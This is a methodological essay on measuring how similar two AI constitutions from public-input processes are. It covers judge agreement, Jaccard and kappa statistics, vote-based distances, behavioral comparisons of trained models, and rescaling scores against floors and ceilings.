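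### Who decides that two principles are the same

The *judge* that scores the pairs can be a person, a model trained for the purpose or a general language model. People understand the demands best, but they often disagree about partial matches. *Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task* (Friedman, Dankin and colleagues, 2021) describes a large collection of such judgments, where several people decided whether each key point represented each argument. A pair counted as a match if at least 60% of them said yes, as a non-match if at most 15% did, and as undecided otherwise.

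In the training data, 17% of pairs were matches and 16% were undecided. The share of arguments with a matching key point was 72% counting only the clear matches and 94% counting the undecided pairs too. A comparison of constitutions could vary just as much if one evaluator accepts undecided pairs and another rejects them, so a published result should include both figures.

Evaluators also need to measure how well the judges agree, but the percentage of pairs they agree on is misleading. Two sets of 75 principles make 5,625 pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. If two judges each accept 50 pairs and have none in common, they still agree on 5,525 pairs, or 98%, because both rejected them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance, and in this example it is −0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

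*Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction and can handle more than two judges. Khosravani and colleagues had three graduate students score whether arguments from several summaries matched their key points and were clear, and obtained an alpha of 0.47. The students may have disagreed partly about clarity, but 0.47 is well below the 0.80 that Moskalewicz and colleagues treat as satisfactory. One person's list of matches is therefore weak evidence, and two people should match the principles separately before they discuss the doubtful pairs.

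Khosravani and colleagues trained their automatic judge to recognize *entailment*, which means that one text follows from another. "Do not give medical advice" entails "do not recommend doses", but the reverse does not hold. They acknowledge that their model may treat a general key point about vaccine side effects as covered by an argument about one side effect. With constitutions, this mistake would make a narrow rule look like a replacement for a broad one. Testing entailment in both directions guards against this, because two principles require the same thing only if each follows from the other.

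General language models need no special training to judge matches, but their verdicts depend on the question they are asked. *BackTrend* (2026), which tests predictions about future research topics, instructs the judge to match two topics only if they are the same specific topic, and not if they are "merely related, adjacent, complementary". This helps rule out loose matches, but it would not rule out a principle that reverses another, because both are on the same topic. A judge of principles needs to be asked whether a response that follows one principle would also follow the other. The answers should distinguish between demands that are the same, broader or narrower, opposite, and unrelated.

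The results also depend on which pairs are sent to the judge. *ListQA* first pairs items by word overlap, then sends only those pairs to a language model. The model can recognize that "championship game" and "title game" mean the same thing, and it can reject a pair with similar words but the wrong year. It cannot recover a correct match if word overlap paired those items with others. An evaluator with two sets of 75 principles could send all 5,625 pairs to the judge. Sending only the five closest candidates by embedding for each principle in both sets reduces this to at most 750 pairs. The embeddings then find related principles, and the judge decides which position each one supports.

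Changing the judge can reverse a comparison. *LLM-TA* (Raza, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used three embedding models and a language-model judge to compare machine-generated themes with 12 human themes from focus groups of parents. It tested one method of generating themes with and without a step in which the model criticized its own work. The extra step reduced the share of human themes with a match when any of the three embedding models was used to judge matches, for example from 75% to 58% with one model, but raised it from 67% to 75% when the language-model judge was used.

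Raza and colleagues also report a "Jaccard similarity", which they calculate by dividing the number of similar pairs by the number of all possible pairs. On this measure, even the human list compared with itself scored only 0.10 to 0.58, depending on the judge. The usual Jaccard index of a list with itself is 1, so their figures aren't comparable with ordinary Jaccard indices.

### The "50% overlap" between two constitutions

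Huang and colleagues matched the public's constitution with Anthropic's by hand. They independently tagged each principle with one or two words, such as "objectivity", looked for principles that overlapped and settled doubtful cases by consensus. In one such case, they decided that the public's principle on sexual harassment just about overlapped with an Anthropic principle against responses that are negative, insulting, harassing or hateful. They report "roughly 50% overlap in concepts" but don't report how often they agreed before discussion.

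Anthropic describes the overlap as one of "concepts and values". Since neither account gives a denominator, the figure could be a share of whole principles or of the ideas considered earlier. The calculations for principles assume that each shared principle matches one principle in the other set.

| Meaning of "50%" | Shared items | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the 95 ideas in each constitution | about 48 ideas | 0.33 |
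| A Jaccard index of 0.50 for ideas | about 63 ideas | 0.50 |
| Half of Anthropic's 58 principles | 29 principles | 0.28 |
| Half of the public's 75 principles | about 38 principles | 0.40 |

If 0.50 were the Jaccard index, two-thirds of each list of ideas would be shared. The word "concepts" suggests a count of ideas, but Anthropic's copy of the public constitution marks in bold whole principles that overlap with the company's own. A second public process could reach "50% overlap" with the first by any of these calculations, so readers could not tell from that phrase alone whether it matched the first more or less closely than Anthropic's own list did.

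Short tags also record a principle's topic better than they record which responses it favors. The public constitution favors the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". One of Anthropic's principles favors responses that show less concern with the AI's own benefits, including "self-improvement". A tagger could reasonably write "improvement" beside both, although the two principles favor different kinds of response. Only reading the full sentences would prevent this mistake. Huang and colleagues avoided it and describe the public principle as absent from Anthropic's constitution.

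Their examples also include looser matches, such as a public principle about contributing to the good of humans paired with an Anthropic principle that favors responses implying that the AI "only has desires for the good of humanity". The public principle concerns the effect of a response, while Anthropic's concerns what the response implies about the AI's motives. A judge who asked whether following one meant following the other would probably reject the pair.

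It is worth searching the other run's menu for each unmatched principle, to learn whether voters there passed over the idea or never had a chance to support it. Huang and colleagues list Anthropic's principle against medical advice among those with no close match in the public constitution. The public menu contained a seed against acting as if giving official medical or legal advice, so the idea was available but did not become a principle. In the running example, this search would find "admit when unsure" on menu A but not "give medical advice".

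### Matching by votes instead of words

Faliszewski and colleagues proposed a way to compare committees using votes, and applying it to principles doesn't require anyone to judge wording. One of their measures of the distance between two candidates, the *Jaccard distance*, is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two candidates' groups of supporters.

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | p |
| 2 | q and s |
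| 3 | p, r and s |
| 4 | q |

Suppose one committee consists of p and q and another of r and s. They share no members, so a set measure would treat them as completely different. But two voters approve p or r and one of them approves both, so the distance between p and r is 0.50. Three voters approve q or s and one of them approves both, so the distance between q and s is 0.67. Pairing p with r and q with s gives a total of 1.17 out of a possible 2. The other pairing gives 1.67, and the method uses the smaller total.

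If the distance is instead the share of all voters who approve exactly one of the two candidates, the same committees are only 0.75 apart. Faliszewski and colleagues explain that this version treats a missing approval as a deliberate rejection, so two candidates become more alike whenever a voter approves neither. The Jaccard distance avoids this assumption by leaving out voters who approve neither candidate. On Polis, a missing vote usually means the participant never saw the statement, so an evaluator should use only the people who voted on both statements in a pair.

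Very few participants may have voted on both statements in a pair. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on an average of 38 of the 275 statements. If Polis had chosen the statements at random, only about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair. With so few people, a share of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Two runs with different participants have no voters in common. The evaluator could solve this by asking a new panel to vote on every selected principle from both runs. The panel would vote on eight statements in the running example and at most 150 for two constitutions of 75.

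Two principles can have mostly the same supporters without meaning the same thing, even when every voter votes on both. Under menu A, 94% of voters agreed with "tell the truth" and 90% with "be easy to use for people with disabilities". If everyone voted on both, at least 84% agreed with both, so the Jaccard distance is at most 0.16. The method would treat honesty and accessibility as near substitutes merely because both are popular.

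Most statements in these processes are popular. For the median statement in Collective Constitutional AI, the shares of agree and disagree votes differed by 75 percentage points. Votes are more informative about contested questions. For example, neither the seed statement favoring the common good nor the one favoring individual liberty had enough support across the two opinion groups to become a principle. If most people who supported one rejected the other, the distance between them would be large, and the votes would show an opposition that a tag such as "individual and society" would hide.

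## Comparing how models behave under each set

The measures so far compare votes or texts, but users see the model's responses. To compare behavior, an evaluator gives a model the same prompts under each constitution and counts how often the responses differ. Rewording the accessibility principle should change the responses little, while reversing the medical principle should change them noticeably, so the evaluator doesn't have to judge from the wording alone whether two principles match. But the result depends on how the evaluator applies the constitutions, which prompts they choose and what they count as the same response.

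### Three ways to apply a constitution

The most direct way to compare how models behave under two constitutions is to train one model on each and keep everything else the same. Huang and colleagues did this with the public's constitution and Anthropic's. Both models had the same pretraining data, human feedback, training prompts, settings, number of steps and random seeds. Without this control, the cause of a difference is unclear. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system from May 2024, but the Spec had also changed in that time. OpenAI believed that most of the gain came from better training, and that some might have come from the new policies.

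Training a large model twice is expensive, and a fair test may need several runs of each because results vary between training runs. Researchers therefore often use small models. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 1,000 example responses each. A larger model had revised half of the responses to follow one of four constitutions.

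Training a model on a constitution does not always change its behavior much. *Reflect* (2026) used one constitution to generate training data for GPT-4.1-mini, then trained the model on that data in two ways. When responses were rated against the constitution, the original model averaged 1.68. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses, raised the average only to 1.70, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, raised it to 4.60. Using this DPO setup with two very different constitutions might have produced two models that behaved like the original, and therefore like each other. DPO can have a larger effect, since Bell and colleagues used it to train the two models that responded so differently to hostile prompts.

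Researchers can avoid the cost of training by putting each constitution in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models this way on 800 questions in medical ethics. Each model answered with no constitution, with the American Medical Association's (AMA) principles, with World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI for health, and with a short "do no harm" prompt. The other nine models then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on 12 criteria. This produced 32,000 answers and over 3.4 million ratings.

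This is the right test if the developer will deploy the constitution as a prompt. It reveals little about how a model would behave after being trained on the constitution, when it has to apply the principles without seeing them in its prompt. The result also depends on the model, as these average scores from MedConstBench show.

| Model | Questions | AMA principles | WHO guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
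| Gemma-3-27B | Ethics questions | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Clinical dilemmas | 1.75 | 1.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ethics questions | 1.73 | 1.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | Clinical dilemmas | 1.67 | 1.25 |

Llama's answers to the dilemmas were much worse under the WHO guidance than under the AMA principles, and worse than with no constitution (1.57). An evaluator who used only Gemma, or only the ethics questions, would have found the two texts interchangeable.

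The third way uses existing responses. For each constitution, a judge picks the best-fitting of two or more responses to a prompt, and the evaluator counts how often the constitutions favor the same one. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations under each of 185 principles, for a total of 333,000 choices. In its August 2025 project on public input, OpenAI tested changes to its Model Spec with the Model Spec Ranker, the model that ranked responses according to the Spec. An automated process ranked the responses again under each proposed change and selected the changes that brought the ranking closer to the participants'. This let OpenAI test a revision without training a model on it.

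This method shows which responses one judge thinks best fit a text, but not what a model would write. For example, if both responses explain how much of a medicine to take, the judge can't choose a refusal, even if the text has a rule against medical advice. OpenAI warns that its ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it interprets the Spec, and that a different base model could give different results.

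A judge that must always choose will do so even when a principle is irrelevant to the conversation. In C3AI, the judge's choices matched people's preferences 57.8% of the time on average, but only 51.3% under a principle of caution about medical advice. That is close to chance, perhaps because few of the conversations were about medicine. Bell and colleagues let their judge abstain when a principle was irrelevant, which keeps such arbitrary choices out of the comparison.

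### What to count as the same response

The simplest unit is whether the model refuses or answers. It is easy to apply and suits the medical principles in the running example, but it would miss "admit when unsure", because a model can answer the same question with or without expressing uncertainty.

Two models can refuse the same request in different ways. When Huang and colleagues asked their models "Should we legalize murder?", the model trained on the public's constitution said it could not recommend legalizing murder, while the one trained on Anthropic's declined to make suggestions about it. The researchers saw this as part of a pattern in which the public's model more often discouraged harm and the other more often avoided the subject. A count of refusals would show little or no difference here, but coding each response for attempts to prevent harm might show a large one.

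Coding responses for themes gives a separate comparison of the models for each theme. Bell and colleagues found that one model tried to reduce harm or redirect the user in 75% of its responses, and the other did so in 37%. The models pointed out risks or consequences at similar rates, 27% and 22%, and a difference that small could be due to chance with 100 prompts each.

A two-way choice can also force an unclear response into the wrong category. One of Del Pinal and colleagues' constitutions described an agent that serves humans and accepts their authority. The model trained on it agreed with surprisingly few statements about deferring to authority, but it mostly hedged and explicitly disagreed with only 5% of them. Counting the hedged answers as disagreement would make the model look as if it had learned the opposite of its constitution. A third category for unclear answers prevents this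 mistake.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They found that asking a model directly for a numerical score often gives inconsistent results, so they had a model describe seven possible answers to each prompt, from strongly opposing a given value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and match each real response to one of these. This kind of scale can capture a change in emphasis between two responses that both count as answers.

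### The same two models on different tests

Huang and colleagues compared their models on several standard tests. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. BBQ uses questions that lack the information needed to answer them, to check whether the model falls back on stereotypes. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of US political groups. For the last two rows of the table, people talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The researchers converted the win rates into *Elo scores*, which are also used to rate chess players, and fixed the score of an existing model, Claude Instant 1.2, at 0.

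| Test | Model trained on the public's constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| BBQ | Less bias on all nine social dimensions | More bias on all nine |
| OpinionQA | 2–3 points less like every political group | 2–3 points more like every political group |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

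The two models perform practically the same on MMLU, GSM8K and helpfulness, but differ consistently on BBQ. The difference in harmlessness is harder to interpret, and Huang and colleagues call it "only just statistically significant". On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. With 500 comparisons per pair of models, the standard error of an even win rate is about 2.2 percentage points.

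Huang and colleagues think the OpinionQA result arose because the public's model refused more often to give opinions, rather than because its opinions were less typical. On disputed questions of fact, it refused less often. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. The two models could therefore have about the same total number of refusals even if the public's model refused more political questions and fewer factual ones.

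To find differences like these, two members of the team read both constitutions and wrote prompts that seemed likely to reveal them. Some prompts quoted a principle found only in the public's constitution, such as the one about giving information without being highly confident in it. The public's model tended to agree with these principles, while the other model tended not to. This is evidence that the public's model learned something from its constitution during training, but a model that agrees with a principle in conversation may still break it when a user asks for facts. Huang and colleagues say that none of their tests directly measures whether the models follow their constitutions.

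Scores on MMLU and GSM8K are useful for checking that training did not damage a model, but they are almost no evidence that two constitutions are alike, as C3AI shows. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one version of a small Llama model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on 15 of those, which they chose with a statistical method that removes redundant principles. The two lists have a Jaccard index of 0.26.

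| Test | 58 principles | 15 principles | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| GSM8K | 0.492 | 0.484 | 0.460 |
| Handling requests for misuse | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |

The model trained on neither list scores about the same on MMLU as the other two, so this test would hardly distinguish a model trained on any constitution from one trained on none. On the misuse test, training had a large effect, but the choice of list made little difference. On the jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the model trained on the shorter list does better by ten points.

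Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, Kundu and colleagues found in 2023 that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. If so, two constitutions could produce equally safe models that still differ in detail.

Del Pinal and colleagues found this pattern with constitutions that disagree about the basis of ethics. One was consequentialist, judging actions by their results, and another was deontological, based on rules that hold whatever the results. The models trained on them did not differ significantly on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The researchers point out that reasonable ethical theories tend to recommend the same response to such requests. In a 360-item test of which ethical statements each model would endorse,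 the consequentialist model agreed more with consequentialist statements and the deontological model with deontological ones.

Even the tie on HarmBench depended on the training prompts. With the same constitutions and test, the consequentialist model was significantly safer than the deontological one when the safety examples covered only harassment instead of many kinds of harm.

### Cohen's kappa

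Suppose the evaluator in the running example trains model A on the principles from menu A and model B on those from menu B, then gives both the same 100 prompts. Both refuse five dangerous requests. Model A also refuses ten medical questions that model B answers. Both answer the other 85 prompts, so they agree on 90 of 100.

Much of this agreement would occur even if the models' refusals had nothing to do with each other, because both models answer most prompts. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

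kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate the models would reach if each kept its own refusal rate but refused prompts at random. Model A refuses 15% of prompts and model B refuses 5%. By chance, both would refuse 0.15 × 0.05 of the prompts and both would answer 0.85 × 0.95 of them, which adds up to 0.815. Kappa is therefore

(0.90 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.46

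This gives a less comfortable picture than 90%. Neither figure reveals that the models disagree on every medical question.

Calculating kappa for the medical questions alone doesn't help. Model A refuses all ten and model B refuses none, so observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa are all 0. A kappa of 0 normally means that the models agree no more than expected by chance, but here they disagree every time. For a group of prompts on one topic, the percentage of prompts on which the models agree is clearer.

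Kappa also changes with the mix of prompts, even if the models stay the same. In each row below, both models refuse every dangerous request, only model A refuses medical questions, and both answer everything else.

| Dangerous prompts | Medical prompts | Other prompts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.46 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 94 | 99% | 0.90 |
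| 5 | 90 | 5 | 10% | 0.01 |

Replacing 45 ordinary prompts with dangerous ones that both models refuse raises kappa from 0.46 to 0.80, although the models disagree just as often. An evaluator could therefore make two constitutions look more similar by adding requests that any model would refuse. Anyone who publishes a kappa needs to report the number of prompts of each kind and the agreement on each kind.

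Judges of behavior need the same agreement check as judges of matches. Zhang and colleagues had three language models decide whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, but *Fleiss' kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two judges, was only 0.42. This implies they would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the Spec, so using a different judge could change which models seem to follow it.

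### Ordinary prompts and provocative ones

The first and last rows of the table on prompt mixes could both come from sincere attempts to test the same two models. An evaluator who samples ordinary conversations will get few medical questions and may conclude that the constitutions are equivalent. Another who writes prompts about the disputed principle will find that the models disagree on nearly all of them, and may conclude that the constitutions have little in common.

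Bell and colleagues give a reason to expect few relevant prompts in ordinary use. When people explained why they preferred one response to another, only 2.5% of their explanations used words related to safety. When people in a different survey described in general how AI should behave, 10.7% did. Many principles that people consider important apply to situations that rarely arise. If 2% of conversations ask for medical advice, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. Even if the models behave alike on all 100 prompts, they could differ on up to about 3% of conversations, at the 95% confidence level.

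Zhang and colleagues show that a deliberate search can push the figures far the other way. They generated over 300,000 prompts that make a model choose between two values, such as doing a task as asked and giving sound business advice. They then tested five OpenAI models. In a random sample of the prompts, the judges flagged at least one model as breaking, or possibly breaking, the Model Spec on 23.9% of prompts. The rate was 82.1% among prompts selected because the five models disagreed strongly. The higher rate shows that the search worked, but neither rate estimates how often users meet the problem, because even the random sample contained only prompts written to set two values against each other.

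The source of the prompts can affect a model's score more than the wording of the constitution does. *EigenBench* (2025) scores existing models by how well their behavior fits a constitution. When the researchers scored five models under five differently worded constitutions for conservatism, each model's Elo scores had a standard deviation of 16 points or less. They then used a single constitution, on universal kindness, with prompts from three sources. Grok 4's score ranged from 1468 to 1559, a standard deviation of at least 38 points, and GPT 4.1 fell from third of the five models to last. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different constitutions, but it suggests that comparing the results of two runs of a public process requires exactly the same test prompts.

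It is best to test the models on both a random sample of real conversations and a targeted set of prompts, and to report the results separately. The random sample shows how often each topic comes up, and the targeted set shows how the models respond to it. OpenAI's February 2025 post describes plans to add cases from real use to its set of difficult prompts. In its August 2025 project, OpenAI had a model grade each conversation from 1 to 5 for relevance to each section of the Spec, then calculated agreement for each section using only the conversations graded 5. An evaluator could do the same for the principles that appear in only one of two constitutions.

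The two results can also be combined. Suppose 2% of real conversations ask for medical advice, the models differ on 90% of a targeted set of such prompts, and they differ on 1% of other conversations. The overall rate of difference is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.028

or 2.8%. For a service with a million conversations a day, that is about 28,000 conversations. A reader needs the 90% as well, because someone who asks about a medicine will usually get a different response.

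The calculation works only if the targeted prompts resemble what users ask. If the evaluator wrote unusually provocative medical questions, the 90% is too high for ordinary ones. Drawing the targeted set from real medical conversations avoids this. The set also has to be large enough. If two models disagree on all ten prompts in a sample, their true rate of agreement could still be as high as 26%. Some rare topics may not appear often enough in real conversations, so the evaluator has to write prompts for them without knowing how often users ask such questions.

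### Equal behavior and the public's choice

There is a good case for treating behavior as the final test, because people who use a model never see most of its constitution. If nobody can tell the two models apart, the choice of menu has made little practical difference to users, however much the texts differ. But someone who needs a medical question answered is worse off if one model stops answering such questions, even if the texts are similar.

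This comparison is difficult because a model may not follow its constitution. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared each of their trained models with the model it started from, using a judge to decide which response better fitted each of Anthropic's 58 principles. Averaged over the principles, the model trained on all 58 won 45.5% of the time and the one trained on 15 won 45.9%. Both results are below the 50% expected from a model that had learned nothing. On a principle favoring friendly responses, the models won only 25.7% and 23.3% of the time, respectively. Their similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two lists are equivalent.

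Both models did better on caution about medical advice. The model trained on all 58 principles won 62.0% of the time, and the one trained on 15 won 63.3%, even though its list did not include that principle. Removing a principle therefore doesn't necessarily remove the behavior. Other principles, or the training conversations themselves, may have produced the caution. The test used 300 prompts from a harmlessness dataset, not medical questions, so it shows little about how either model would respond to someone asking about a dose.

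In the extreme case, a training method that ignored the constitution would produce the same model from opposite texts. Comparing behavior would then show perfect stability even if changing the menu had reversed every principle. Similar behavior does not imply similar texts even when the texts do fit the behavior. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports two constitutions with substantially different content that predict people's preferences almost equally well.

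A constitution may also outlast the model, and two constitutions that seem equivalent today could have different effects when the developer applies them to a new model. The AMA and WHO texts had nearly equal effects on Gemma but very different effects on Llama. A difference in behavior doesn't prove that the texts differ, either. Zhang and colleagues found over 20,000 prompts to which OpenAI's models responded very differently, although all had been trained to follow the same Spec.

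An evaluator can check whether equal behavior is evidence of similar constitutions by testing each principle that appears in only one of them. The test is whether the model trained on that principle follows it more often than the other model does. In the running example, model A refused all ten medical questions and model B answered them all, so both followed their constitutions. If both had answered all ten, they would have agreed on every prompt, but only because model A had not followed its rule. The evaluator would then have to go back to the votes and the principles to find out whether changing the menu had changed what the public chose.

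## Giving a score a floor and a ceiling

The embedding measures give the two sets in the running example a mean best match of 0.83 and a cosine of averages of 0.92. These scores mean little on their own, because two sets of principles with nothing in common can score well above 0, and two runs with the same menu would rarely score 1. An evaluator needs to apply the same measure to cases where the right answer is already known.

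Three comparisons help. Comparing a set with itself checks whether the measure recognizes identical principles. Running the process again with the same menu shows how much the outcome varies by chance, and the average score between such runs is the *ceiling*. Comparing unrelated or randomly selected sets shows how much similarity appears without any real agreement, and that score is the *floor*. The evaluator then calculates

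rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A result of 0 means the two outcomes are no more alike than unrelated ones, and 1 means changing the menu made no more difference than rerunning the process with the same menu. An evaluator who can't do reruns can set the ceiling by comparing an outcome with itself, but ordinary noise then counts as an effect of changing the menu.

The rescaled score is easiest to interpret when every surviving principle scores the ceiling and every replaced one scores the floor. If a share c survives, the average is c × ceiling + (1 − c) × floor, which rescales to c. In the earlier example where different principles had a cosine of 0.3, two sets of five that shared 40% of their principles scored 0.58 on mean best match and 0.81 on the cosine of averages. The floors were 0.30 and 0.68, so with a ceiling of 1 both scores rescale to about 0.40. With the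 same floors and ceiling, the scores of 0.83 and 0.92 in the running example both rescale to about 0.75.

Rescaling puts measures on a common scale but doesn't correct their errors. The reversed medical principle still counts as a close match in the score of 0.75. Rescaling also magnifies small errors when the floor is close to the ceiling. For sets of 75 principles, the cosine of averages ranged only from 0.97 to 1, so an error of 0.003 in the raw score would change the rescaled score by 0.1.

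### A set compared with itself

The Jaccard index of a set with itself is always 1, but a language-model judge may not give identical sets a perfect score, as a study of Inverse Constitutional AI shows. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which infers principles that would explain people's choices between pairs of responses. A language model proposes principles for each pair, and software clusters similar proposals and keeps one from each cluster at random. The model then tests how well each principle predicts the choices, and the best ones form the constitution.

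In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) found that many of the proposed principles were too specific, such as one favoring the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Their first improved version asked the model for more general principles and kept the one nearest the center of each cluster. Their second version also grouped pairs whose responses differed in similar ways, so the model could propose principles from three pairs at once.

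To test these versions against a known answer, they took five principles from the original Constitutional AI paper and had GPT-4o rewrite responses to follow them. This produced 150 response pairs, 100 for extracting principles and 50 for testing. A language model rated the similarity of extracted and original principles from 1 to 10, and an optimal matching paired them. In a separate test, a model read each constitution and chose a response from each of the 50 test pairs. The rescaled column in this table uses the self-comparison as the ceiling and the unrelated constitution as the floor.

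| Constitution | Similarity to the original five | Rescaled similarity | Choices recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5.8 | 1 | not reported |
| Second improved version | 5.4 | 0.89 | 93% |
| First improved version | 5.0 | 0.78 | 94% |
| Existing method | 5.0 | 0.78 | 92% |
| Unrelated principles | 2.2 | 0 | 62.5% |

The unrelated constitution consisted of rules such as preferring cats to dogs, adapted from Findeis and colleagues. Without the first and last rows, a reader would probably take 5.0 out of 10 to mean the method recovered about half of the original. Henneking and Beger advise comparing the scores with 5.8 instead of 10. Subtracting the floor as well raises the estimate from about half to 0.78.

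The self-comparison also casts doubt on the judge. An optimal matching could have paired every principle with itself, so the judge must have given identical principles an average of 5.8 or less. Henneking and Beger question the model's ability to match and rate principles. They suggest that differences in phrasing may be partly to blame, although they had told the judge to ignore these. A judge that is unreliable on identical principles may also be unreliable on similar ones, and rescaling cannot fix that. With only five principles, the gap between 5.0 and 5.4 is two points in total, which could come from a single pair.

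The test on choices ranked the two improved versions in the opposite order, but the difference is too small to matter, because with 50 pairs the standard error of a 93% success rate is about 3.6 points. This test also needed its own floor, because the unrelated constitution recovered 62.5% of choices, while guessing would recover 50%. Henneking and Beger suspect that the model avoided harmful responses whatever its instructions.

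The floor matters more on real preference data. On 500 unaltered test pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, the three extracted constitutions recovered about 61% of the choices and the unrelated one recovered 56.6%. The extracted principles seem to help by 11 points over guessing, but by only four over irrelevant principles.

### The same menu run again

A self-comparison tests the measure but not the process that produced the set. Even without a rerun, the votes give a rough idea of how often the principles on the law and on uncertainty would trade fifth place by chance. Suppose each statement received 139 votes, the average in Collective Constitutional AI, and the true rates of agreement are the 80% and 78% measured under menu A. The standard error of the two-point gap is

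√(0.80 × 0.20/139 + 0.78 × 0.22/139) = 0.049

or 4.9 points, if errors in the two rates are independent. The uncertainty principle would then come out ahead of the law principle in about 34% of reruns with menu A. With 1,000 votes on each statement, this would fall to about 14%. The swap is therefore weak evidence that the menu changed anything.

Scores can vary much more between reruns under one constitution than under another. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) simulates societies of AI agents that follow written principles. Over ten runs, one constitution scored from 0.15 to 0.35, while another stayed between 0.550 and 0.570. A difference of 0.10 after a change of menu would be ordinary given the first constitution's variation, but it would be five times the second's entire range. An evaluator should therefore rerun both menus, because their scores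 may vary by different amounts.

Judges also vary when they repeat the same task. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* measured how often language models agreed about which of two responses better fitted a principle, counting only cases where the principle applied. Different models agreed 73.0% of the time, but a model agreed with its own earlier answers only 80.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On a scale where 50% is 0 and 100% is 1, agreement between models is 0.46. If 80.5% is 1 instead, it rises to 0.75, so much of the apparent disagreement between models comes from each model's own inconsistency.

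Findeis and colleagues ran their main experiments with six random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of how accurately the constitutions predicted people's choices. This shows how much accuracy varied between runs, but not how much the principles did, because the principles could have changed with little effect on accuracy.

Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026) compared the content of repeated runs in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*. They gave three language models the transcript of an interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. Each model looked for themes six times, using a different random seed for each run. For each of a model's 15 pairs of runs, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for which themes were present and the cosine similarity of the theme descriptions.

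| Model | Mean kappa | Range of kappa | Mean cosine | Runs in which each consensus theme appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.907 | 0.745–0.977 | 95.3% | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.853 | 0.672–0.988 | 92.6% | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.842 | 0.604–1.000 | 92.1% | 6, 5, 4, 4 |

A *consensus theme* is one that appeared in at least three of the six runs, and the researchers treated two themes as the same if their cosine was above 0.70. None of Gemini's themes appeared in all six runs, and three of its six consensus themes appeared in only three, even though the averages suggest that its analysis hardly changed from run to run.

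Suppose an evaluator picks two of Gemini's runs at random. A theme found in five runs has a 10/15 chance of being in both, one found in four has a 6/15 chance, and one found in three has a 3/15 chance. On average, two runs therefore share 2.3 consensus themes and each run contains 3.8, so the shared fraction is about 0.61. If a constitution were that unstable, two runs with the same menu would differ in almost two of every five principles.

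The kappa of 0.907 is also hard to reconcile with the theme counts. If a theme appears in five of six runs, the five pairs of runs that include the sixth disagree about it. Themes that appear in three or four runs produce more disagreement. Gemini's average agreement could therefore be at most 67%, and kappa cannot exceed the agreement rate. Jain and colleagues may have grouped themes more loosely when they calculated kappa. Gemini's pairwise cosines, which they describe as mostly between 0.78 and 0.91, do not fit a mean of 95.3% either.

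The study used only one transcript, so its figures may not apply to other material. Jain and colleagues also had no human analysis to compare with the models', and they point out that consistent results are not necessarily accurate. Still, the theme counts are a good reason to publish how often each principle reappears when the analysis is rerun, alongside any average similarity.

### Unrelated and random sets

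The floor depends on which text the evaluator chooses as the unrelated one. Rules about cats and dogs are easy to tell apart from rules about AI conduct, so they give a low floor and a high rescaled score. An AI constitution about different matters would share more vocabulary and give a higher floor. When the menu of statements changes, the most relevant floor usually comes from picking statements at random from the two menus, because it includes the similarity that comes from the menus themselves, before anyone votes.

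For a count of shared principles, the evaluator can calculate this floor exactly. In the running example, each run selects five of ten statements, so a statement on both menus has a 1/2 chance of being selected in each run and a 1/4 chance of being selected in both. Eight statements are on both menus, so random selection gives two shared principles on average, the same number that the voters' choices produced.

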